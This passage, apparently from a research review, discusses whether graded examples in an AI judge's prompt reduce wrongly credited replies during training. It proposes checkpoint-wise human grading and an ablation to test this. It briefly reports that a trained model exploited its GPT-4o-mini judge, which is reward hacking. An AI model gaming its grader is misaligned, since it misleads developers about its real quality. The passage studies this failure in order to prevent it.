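Graded examples might help a training judge avoid giving credit wrongly, but none of these studies tested the same judge with and without them. Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt contains five short graded examples, on topics such as saving electricity and photosynthesis. GPT-4o-mini had these examples throughout, and the trained model still exploited it. But the examples come from unrelated rubrics, and Huynh and colleagues found that such examples hardly helped on yes-or-no questions.

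Examples from the rule being enforced could be more useful, particularly replies that meet only part of a criterion or only imply what it requires. Like a rubric, they would probably need updating as the trained model's replies change. At each checkpoint, a developer could have people grade a sample of newly credited replies and add the ones the judge credited wrongly to its prompt. The developer could test this by training once with the examples and once without, then comparing the exploitation rates.

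Graded examples are less likely to help when the rubric omits something. If the judge answers one question per criterion, an example showing that people disliked a long, rambling reply has no effect on the score unless some criterion covers length or relevance. Without such a criterion, only a judge that gives one overall score could take the example into account.
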